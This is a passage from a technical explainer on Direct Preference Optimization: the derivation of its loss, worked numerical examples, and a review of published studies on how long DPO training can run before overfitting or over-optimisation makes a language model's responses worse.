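# Overfitting in language models trained for too long with Direct Preference Optimization

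## What does DPO optimise, and what counts as overfitting?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has judged one response better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high-scoring responses. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model on the pairs with a single classification loss. The method is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists it among the training stages of the open model Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, though he thinks it leads to a good model rather than the best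 one.

DPO's known weakness is that more training can make the model's responses worse, even as the training loss keeps falling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) often saw this decline begin before the model had gone through the dataset once. Overfitting and over-optimisation are different failures, though people use both names for this problem and sometimes treat them as synonyms. The difference follows from what the DPO loss does and does not measure.

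### Preference pairs and the SFT model

A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because that product is tiny, people work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of about a hundred tokens might have a log-probability of −120.

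After pretraining, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train it to maximise the probability of example responses. DPO training starts from this SFT model and keeps a frozen copy as the reference model, against which the loss measures change.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the textbook procedure, the SFT model writes both responses and people pick the better one. Real datasets are often made differently. According to Lambert, most DPO today relies on labels from a strong model. The responses may also come from other sources. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes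 GPT-4. When the SFT model behind the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the pairs.

### From reward to loss

The derivation starts from the same objective as RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

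Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good the response is, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the model, of the log-ratio $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

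This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The expression would itself be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, since the reweighted probabilities do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs this and only adds a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions coincide, so the best model is the reweighted reference:

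$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model and one has a reward 0.2 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the better one ends up $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the other, compared with only about 1.2 times with $\beta=1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward:

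$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Preference data contain choices and no rewards. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, under which a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What is left contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply. The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum, and to look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of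 a response, its log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a single pair is therefore $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$.

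The derivation guarantees that the DPO loss and the original objective have the same solution only if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the data determine the reward of every response. With a finite set of pairs, the reward that DPO fits is an estimate, and Barla and colleagues object that DPO, like RLHF, treats this estimate as exact. The loss also has no separate KL penalty. The constraint is implicit in the use of the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, so no part of the loss measures how far the model as a whole has moved.

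### One pair in numbers

In one example, $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the chosen response and −118 to the rejected one. After some training, the policy assigns them −115 and −128.

| | At the start | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −120 | −115 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −118 | −128 |
| Implicit reward of the chosen response | 0 | 0.5 |
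| Implicit reward of the rejected response | 0 | −1.0 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.201 |
| σ(−margin) | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The log-ratios are +5 and −10, and a tenth of their difference is the margin of 1.5. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. This is true even for this pair, whose rejected response was the more probable, because the loss depends on how the responses' probabilities have changed relative to the reference, not on which response is more probable. Although the margin is small, the chosen response has become about 150 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less probable.

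The last row of the table governs the strength of the next update. The gradient of the loss for one pair, the direction and size of the change in the parameters, is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the part in square brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ scales this push. For this pair, the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, so the pair now has a little over a third of its initial weight. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have a factor above 0.5.

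The loss would have been the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had dropped to −125 and that of the rejected one to −138. The log-ratios would then be −5 and −20, and the margin would again be 1.5. Lambert stresses that the loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

### Training without sampling

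In the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, the model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developers compute the KL penalty on those responses. DPO has no such stage and trains on responses that exist before training begins. At each step, the program computes the model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses and adjusts the parameters. Avoiding text generation during training is a large part of DPO's appeal, since it is slow and expensive.

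It also means that the loss is averaged over responses in a dataset, while the objective is averaged over responses that the model would write. If the model begins to favour text that appears in no pair, the loss does not directly reflect low response quality or a large KL divergence. The loss on pairs held out of training has the same limitation, because those responses also come from a dataset.

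The usual training metrics have the same limitation. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, lists the metrics that the software records during training: the loss, the average implicit rewards, the average margin, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. A developer can compute all of them without having the model generate any text.

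### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Overfitting has its usual machine learning meaning here, which is that the training objective keeps improving while the loss or ranking accuracy on held-out pairs gets worse. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) links this risk to limited datasets, on which DPO can fit noisy or uninformative preference labels.

Held-out loss and held-out accuracy need not change together. For example, a model might rank seven of ten held-out pairs correctly with a margin of 1.5 and three wrongly with a margin of −1.5, giving an average loss of 0.65. If further training doubles every margin, the accuracy stays at 70%, but the loss rises to 0.95, worse than the untrained model's 0.693, because each wrong pair now has a loss of about 3.05. Judged by its loss, the model has overfitted badly, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

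Over-optimisation concerns the responses that the model writes. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied RLHF, not DPO. Others had already seen the effect, but the cost of human labels had made careful measurement difficult. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they then optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold model's score for its responses rose at first and later declined. Over-optimisation means optimising against an imperfect proxy for so long that results on the real objective get worse.

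DPO has no separate stand-in of this kind, so it was not obvious that the term "over-optimisation" applied. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight late drop in their own results was an instance of it, but left the question open. The 2024 study of scaling laws by Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found the same rise and fall. For DPO, over-optimisation therefore means that the training objective keeps improving while the model's own responses get worse.

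A run can overfit without over-optimising. The usual example is *Zephyr* (2023), the paper on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. After one epoch of DPO (one full pass over the training pairs), the model ranked those pairs perfectly, which the paper describes as strong overfitting. Yet the version trained for three epochs scored best on two tests of chat quality. The case is suggestive rather than conclusive, because perfect accuracy on the training pairs shows that the model had memorised them, not that its held-out loss had risen. Still, the ten-pair calculation shows that growing confidence on a few misranked pairs is enough to make the average loss much worse, and this need not change what the model writes.

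Held-out figures can also improve while the model's responses deteriorate. Both responses of a held-out pair can lose probability, as with −125 and −138 above, while the pair keeps a healthy margin and a low loss. The lost probability goes to other texts, and if those are worse, the model's responses get worse. Rafailov and colleagues compared many checkpoints (saved copies of a model) trained to summarise Reddit posts. For DPO, they found little or no correlation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the summaries, and the loss was no better a guide. This is weaker evidence than a single run in which the held-out loss improves as quality falls, but it fits Barla and colleagues' description of validation loss as a loose proxy for what matters.

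### How researchers measure the quality of responses

Detecting over-optimisation requires judging text that the model generates. In a few artificial tasks, the true reward is known. For example, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier both to generate the preferences and to score the results. For summaries or conversation, the true reward is unknown, and the standard measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed comparison response. The comparison may be a human-written summary, the chosen response from a test pair, or another model's output. The judge is usually a strong language model, because human judgements are slow and costly.

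The reliability of such a judge depends partly on its prompt. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters on pairs of summaries, one from a DPO model and one from a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The human raters preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it only 47% of the time when prompted just to choose the better summary, thus favouring PPO overall, and 54% when also prompted to judge which was more concise. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 70% of individual pairs under the first prompt and 67% under the second, while humans agreed with each other on 65%. Despite this level of agreement, GPT-4 consistently favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

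A judge's bias toward longer responses is a particular problem when studying long DPO runs. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which models trained with DPO wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, with no gain in true win rate after a certain point. If the judge rewards length, the raw win rate can hold steady or rise late in a run even as the quality of the content stagnates or declines.

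*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) proposed a length correction for AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judge compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model's identity and the difference in length between the two responses. The length-controlled win rate is the average preference the regression predicts when that difference is set to zero. *RainbowPO* reports that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, from about 0.93 to 0.98. The regression adjusts only for length, so other differences between the judge's preferences and those of humans still affect the score, except where they correlate with length.

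## How soon does a DPO run start to make the model worse?

Published results range from a peak within the first tenth of an epoch to gains that last for three epochs or more. The evidence for an early peak comes mainly from two 2024 studies, both of which used GPT-4, a judge biased toward long answers. Other groups trained for longer and saw their results hold steady or improve. Here, "worse" means worse than the same run at its best, so a model can be well past its peak and still write better responses than the SFT model it started from.

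### Early peaks on Reddit summaries

The most detailed measurements come from the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. They used three models from Pythia, an open family from 2023, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had compared. After SFT on the same dataset, each model went through preference training with the DPO loss or one of two alternatives, IPO and SLiC, which also train the model directly on pairs. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, giving 63 configurations. Each run lasted one epoch, with 128 pairs per step. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, rose to 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first 150 steps. They scored each model by having it summarise 256 held-out posts and asking GPT-4 Turbo to compare each summary with the one in the dataset. The order of the two summaries was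 random because such judges tend to choose the summary in one position more often.

The finished runs trace a hump. The study calls the distance from the reference that β permits the KL budget, so a low β means a large budget. Up to a point, runs with a larger budget had higher win rates, and beyond that point they had lower ones. Each point on this curve is the end of a separate run, however, so the curve alone does not show when a run goes wrong. For that, Rafailov and colleagues also evaluated four evenly spaced checkpoints within the epoch. Among the 6.9B runs with weak regularisation, most reached their best win rate in the first 25% of the epoch and then declined while the KL divergence kept rising. The two smaller sizes behaved in much the same way. (The appendix on these sizes places the decline particularly "under a low KL budget", which contradicts the main text unless it means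 a low β.)

This is very early. One epoch is about 720 steps, so a quarter of it is 180 steps, or 23,000 pairs. Warm-up takes up 150 of those steps, so the models had trained at the full learning rate for only about 30. They had also not seen any pair twice, so the decline cannot be due to repeated examples, the most familiar cause of overfitting.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain. If the first checkpoint in a run has the highest score, the true peak could lie anywhere between the start of training and the second checkpoint. The scores are also noisy. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two neighbouring checkpoints of a single run could be chance. The finding is credible mainly because the same pattern appears across loss functions and model sizes.

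The study also offers another way to locate the peak, by distance travelled instead of steps taken. Gao and colleagues had described over-optimisation in RLHF with a formula that relates quality to the square root of the KL divergence, written $d$. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to their win rates:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. The derivative, $a-b-b\log d$, is zero at the peak, where $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$ did roughly as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall but don't favor this equation over others with that shape. If the decline depends on distance, it doesn't begin at the same step in every DPO run. A run with a low β or large updates would cover the distance in fewer steps.

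It is less clear how far these results apply to other models. Rafailov and colleagues repeated part of the work on a dialogue dataset with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, and found the same trade-off between KL divergence and win rate. They compared values of β in that experiment, so it supports the hump but doesn't show when in training the win rate peaks. The 1B Pythia model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the 6.9B model was less prone to it, so a much larger or better-trained model might peak later. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models and left that to future work.

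### A plateau in dialogue

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues found an even earlier peak. They were trying to explain why a dialogue model in the original DPO paper had reached its best performance within a few hundred steps and then stopped improving. Users of open models had reported similar behaviour.

They trained the 2.8B Pythia model for two epochs on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection (HH), which contains conversations with an AI assistant and human rankings of its replies. They set β to 0.1 and otherwise used the default settings of the original DPO code, including a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At intervals they measured the length of the model's responses, their KL divergence from the reference model, and their win rate against the chosen responses, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

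Within the first 10% of the first epoch, the responses became almost twice as long as those of the SFT model, and the win rate reached its highest level. Over the rest of the two epochs, the length and the KL divergence kept growing, but the win rate did not improve. Park and colleagues do not report that it fell, so this experiment shows a plateau, which is weaker evidence of harm than the Reddit curves.

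The growth in length is out of proportion to the difference in the data, where the chosen responses in HH average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5%. Park and colleagues think that the model quickly exploits this small bias, that GPT-4 rates the longer text higher, and that the model then fails to learn the subtler features of a good answer. In support, they report a second run with a length penalty in the loss. It improved steadily through both epochs and finished with a higher win rate, at under 40% of the KL divergence and little more than half the response length. The model, data, β and number of epochs were the same, so training for that many steps does not always cause an early plateau. However, the comparison uses only one run of each kind.

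The flat win rate could also hide a decline in content, because the curve is not corrected for the judge's preference for longer responses. But length does not fully explain over-optimisation, since models trained with the length penalty also over-optimised in the later Reddit experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that DPO does not always double response length. Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7B model from Microsoft, for one epoch on UltraFeedback, with the same β and training setup. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the average response grew from 252 to 276 tokens, or 9%, and the score rose from 5.92 to 6.48. Either the model or the data could explain the difference from the HH experiment, since both changed, and the test covers only the end of the epoch. Still, the result shows that a full epoch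 at β = 0.1 can improve a small model without making its responses much longer.

### Zephyr's three epochs

*Zephyr*, the chat model that did best after three epochs despite memorising its training pairs, was also trained on UltraFeedback. The developers started from Mistral 7B, gave it one epoch of SFT on about 200,000 dialogues, and then ran DPO on one pair for each of 64,000 prompts. Like Park and colleagues, they updated all the model's weights and used β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which makes Zephyr a useful comparison with the HH experiment. With 32 pairs per step, three epochs are about 6,000 updates.

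The scores at each stage were as follows. AlpacaEval here means the original version, which has no correction for length.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% |

On AlpacaEval, one epoch of DPO made almost no difference, but training for three epochs instead of one raised the win rate by 4.5 points. The reported errors on these win rates are a little over one point, so that gain is probably real. The difference of a third of a point on MT-Bench is less certain, because the benchmark has only 160 questions, counting both turns.

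The developers trained separate models for one, two and three epochs, each on a linear schedule that lowers the learning rate towards zero by the end of the run. A one-epoch run has therefore nearly stopped learning when the epoch ends, while a three-epoch run is still at about three quarters of its peak rate at that point. The table compares complete training plans, which is the choice a developer faces, but unlike the Reddit checkpoints, it does not show how a single run changes over time. GPT-4 also graded both benchmarks, so some of the late gain may come from longer answers.

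*Zephyr* also found that longer DPO training lowered the model's performance after more than one epoch of SFT, even though the preference data and DPO settings had not changed. People who cite the paper as proof that overfitting is harmless tend to leave this result out. The same number of DPO epochs could help or harm the model depending on how long SFT had lasted.

### Longer runs on narrow tasks

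Several other groups have trained for more than one epoch on tasks where success is clearly defined. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, wanted a chatbot to follow instructions not to mention a given subject, which they call the pink elephant. For example, a chatbot acting as a British university adviser might have to avoid mentioning American universities. They generated 162,000 conversations that ended with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden subject, then had a language model rewrite the last reply to remove it. They used the rewritten reply as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They trained OpenHermes 7B, a model derived from Llama 2, on these pairs at β = 0.5.

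On validation conversations, the model avoided the subject 65.6% of the time before DPO, 80.2% after one epoch, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. Castricato and colleagues call the gains after the first epoch marginal. Their margins of error for similar rates on the test set are about one point, so the increase from the first epoch to the second could be noise, but there is clearly no decline. They suggest the high β may be the reason, but did not test a lower one.

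GPT-4 had to judge only whether a reply mentioned the subject, so a bias toward long or polished answers would have little effect. It agreed with two human annotators on 98.5% and 94.5% of 200 examples. However, this measure would miss a loss of quality elsewhere. Castricato and colleagues chose the one-epoch models as their final ones to preserve general chat ability. After one epoch, the 7B model's MT-Bench score had risen slightly, from 5.19 to 5.28, while the 13B model's had fallen from 6.28 to 6.09. They report no MT-Bench scores for the second and third epochs, so it is unclear whether the extra avoidance came with a loss of chat ability.

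The longest runs in this group trained models to forecast events. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, took questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had each model reason through each question twice, ending each time with a probability. The response whose probability was closer to the outcome became the chosen response. This gave 9,427 pairs for each of two 14B models, Phi-4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times the rate in the Pythia experiments, although the two rates are not directly comparable because an adapter has far fewer weights to train.

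Accuracy levelled off at the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and at the fourth for the DeepSeek model. Forecasts were also measured by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 2,300 later questions, the average score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek. Control models trained on the same material with random labels scored 0.214 for Phi-4 and 0.212 for DeepSeek, so most of the gain came from the preferences.

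This is good evidence that several epochs of DPO can be useful, but it does not establish the best stopping point. Turtel and colleagues do not state which questions they used for the epoch-by-epoch curve. If they used the test questions to choose the epoch, the final result may look slightly better than it should. The forecasts also became more extreme, which the average does not show. For DeepSeek, the share of very accurate forecasts, with a Brier score below 0.05, rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while the share of very poor ones, above 0.5, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. This trade-off was favourable here, but a shorter run might be better for a task that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

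*THaLLE* (2024), a technical report from KBTG Labs, compares DPO with SFT on mock exams for financial analysts and reports that DPO overfitted more slowly. The developers used adapters to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on about 9,400 questions. For DPO, they paired correct reasoning with faulty reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Early SFT runs with poorly chosen settings left Llama 3 worse than it began, whereas DPO consistently improved it. The developers attribute DPO's advantage to the restraining effect of the reference model.

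The scores in *THaLLE* suggest that DPO may have overfitted more slowly because the models learned less from it, and smaller changes are less likely to damage a model. On the 2020 exam, Qwen2 scored 57.4% before training, 58.9% after DPO and 66.8% after SFT. For both base models, SFT scored higher than DPO on all three exams. The paper describes the rates of overfitting only in words, so it doesn't show when a DPO run would peak.

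### A decline between two epochs and four

One experiment on a narrow task appears to show harm from longer training. In *Latent Molecular Rollout Towards Causal World Models*, Wang (2026) adapted Qwen3 8B to propose changes to a molecule that would shift its acidity towards a target. Wang trained the model with one epoch of SFT on selected outputs, then applied DPO with adapters. The main measure, direction accuracy (the share of cases in which the proposed molecule shifts the acidity the right way), was 71.4% after two epochs of DPO and 63.5% in a separate run of four epochs.

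The test set has 255 cases, so the drop amounts to 20 cases. Over the same interval, the number of outputs that could not be scored also rose by 20, from 9 to 29. Wang keeps these cases in the total and treats each as if the model had left the starting molecule unchanged. If they count as failures, as seems likely, accuracy among the scored outputs was 74.0% after two epochs and 71.7% after four. The longer run would then have damaged the model's ability to produce usable molecules far more than its ability to choose which change to make.

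The published p-values, 0.22 and 0.37, come from comparing each run with a predictor that always gives the same answer. Neither run was significantly better than that predictor, and the p-values do not test the difference between the runs. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that difference, but both runs were evaluated on the same 255 cases, so a proper test would pair them case by case. SFT showed a similar pattern, with direction accuracy falling from 68.6% after one epoch to 65.1% after three and the number of unscored outputs rising from 3 to 13. The experiment is a reason to check whether outputs remain usable in a long run, but it is not strong evidence of a problem specific to DPO.

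### What could explain the disagreement?

The studies differ in so many respects that their results do not contradict each other directly.

| Study | Model | Data | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries | Seven values | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | GPT-4 win rate | With weak regularisation, most 6.9B runs peak in the first 25% of the epoch, then decline |
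| Park and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | HH dialogues | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | GPT-4 win rate | Peak within 10% of the first epoch, then no improvement |
| *Zephyr* | Mistral 7B | 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 to 3 | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Best after three epochs; longer DPO harmful after extra SFT |
| Castricato and colleagues | OpenHermes 7B | 162,000 synthetic conversations | 0.5 | – | 3 | Avoidance of a forbidden subject | Large gain in the first epoch, small gains later |
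| Turtel and colleagues | Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, 14B, adapters | 9,427 pairs of forecasts | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 or more for Phi-4 | Forecasting accuracy | Levels off at the fifth and fourth epochs |
| *THaLLE* | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, adapters | About 9,400 exam questions | – | – | – | Exam accuracy | Overfits more slowly than SFT, but gains less |
| Wang | Qwen3 8B, adapters | Pairs of molecules | – | – | 2 and 4 | Direction accuracy | 71.4% after two epochs, 63.5% after four |

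Part of the disagreement comes from counting in epochs. Five epochs of the forecasting data amount to about 47,000 pairs, half of one epoch of the Reddit data. The plateau at the fourth or fifth epoch is therefore closer to the early Reddit peak, at no more than about 23,000 pairs, than it looks when measured in epochs. Counting pairs makes other cases harder to reconcile. *Zephyr*'s best model had processed 192,000 pairs, counting repeats, and the pink elephant model was still improving slightly after more than 460,000.

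β is an obvious candidate, and Rafailov and colleagues did test it: early peaks were typical of their weakly regularised runs. It may well explain why the pink elephant model, with β = 0.5, showed no decline. But it cannot explain the contrast between HH and *Zephyr*, where β was 0.1 in both cases. The peak learning rate was also the same, although *Zephyr*'s smaller batches meant four times as many updates for the same number of pairs, and its learning rate shrank as training went on. None of the comparisons above isolates the learning rate or its schedule, which leaves a large gap, because both affect how far a model moves in a given number of steps.

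*Zephyr* provides direct evidence that the starting model matters. Longer DPO training improved its model, but made it worse when the model had first been given additional SFT. The Pythia models differ from Mistral 7B in much more than their SFT, and the human preferences in HH and the Reddit data differ from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. Responses grew only modestly longer when Park and colleagues trained Phi-2 on UltraFeedback, which is consistent with either the model or the dataset being responsible, but none of these studies trained the same model on both kinds of preference data and followed its checkpoints.

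Adapters might delay a decline by limiting what training can change. The forecasting results are consistent with that, but the model in *Zephyr* improved for three epochs without adapters, and Wang's results got worse even with them. A fair test would train the same model on the same pairs with and without adapters, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

The effects of the kind of task and the way it is measured are harder to separate. The early peaks come from open-ended writing, scored by a judge biased toward longer responses. Most of the longer runs whose scores did not fall trained a single skill with a clear criterion of success. It may be easier to keep learning a narrow task, or the measure may miss damage outside the skill it tests. Scoring every checkpoint of a run like the pink elephant one on both the trained skill and general conversation would help distinguish these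 explanations. Castricato and colleagues made that comparison for their one-epoch models, but not for the later epochs, where the two scores would be most likely to diverge.

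## Why does the loss keep pushing after a preference is learned?

The DPO loss for a single pair, $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, falls as the margin grows and approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that this leaves DPO prone to overfitting at every value of β. Their argument correctly describes where training would end if it continued forever, but it explains less well why some runs go wrong within one epoch.

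### The best margin for one pair

Suppose that 80% of people would prefer the first of two responses. If a dataset contained many people's verdicts on this pair, the average loss at margin $m$ would be

$$-0.8\log\sigma(m)-0.2\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative is $\sigma(m)-0.8$, which is zero at $m=\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. At that margin, the gradients from verdicts for the second response cancel those from verdicts for the first. Dividing by β gives the gap between the two log-ratios, which is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5. This gap is finite, but at β = 0.1 it makes the first response about a million times more probable relative to the second than it was under the reference model, compared with 16 times at β = 0.5.

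Most preference datasets have one verdict per pair, so the observed preference rate is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is then $\sigma(m)-1$, which is negative at every margin. The optimal margin and gap are therefore infinite for any value of β, and a model that reached this optimum would give the rejected response a probability of zero. Adding raters reduces the problem only slowly. If each rater has an 80% chance of preferring the first response, five independent raters would all choose it about a third of the time ($0.8^5=0.33$).

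Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds of being preferred, $\log(q/(1-q))$, which DPO and RLHF both maximise when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Raising a preference rate from 95% to 98.7% increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 50% to 80%. The log-odds also have no upper limit, so a preference close enough to certainty outweighs any fixed KL penalty.

RLHF trains its reward model with the same kind of loss, so the ideal rewards are infinite there too. But in practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits the data, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy during reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues think DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model, though they grant that early stopping can provide some of it.

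They also tested the argument on a toy problem with three possible responses and three recorded preferences, which put the responses in a clear order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to the top response at every β they tried. They expect the opposite case, where DPO drives the probability of a response with no recorded win to zero, to be more common in real data. Most rejected responses in a language-model dataset have no recorded win because they appear once and lose.

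### How fast does the margin grow?

An infinite optimum matters little if training approaches it slowly enough. The speed is easy to calculate in an idealised case where training repeats indefinitely on a single preference pair. This case assumes plain gradient descent with a small, fixed learning rate $\eta$ and a log-ratio gap that is linear in the parameters.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) writes out the update for this linear case. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the features of the two responses, meaning the numbers by which the model represents them. One step changes the parameters by $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\delta$, which raises the margin by $k\,\sigma(-m)$, where $k=\eta\beta^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Treating the steps as continuous time $t$ gives

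$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{k}{1+e^{m}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m+e^{m}=1+kt$$

when the margin starts at zero. Early on, the margin grows at a nearly constant rate. Once it is large, the push is approximately $e^{-m}$ and the margin is approximately $\ln(kt)$. Each doubling of training time then adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the margin. At β = 0.1, that is another 6.9 on the log-ratio gap, which makes the rejected response a further thousand times less probable relative to the chosen one.

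The next table shows such a pair over time at β = 0.1. One unit of time is how long the pair takes to reach a margin of 1.5.

| Training time | Margin | Log-ratio gap | Loss | σ(−margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 15.0 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 21.8 | 0.107 | 0.10 |
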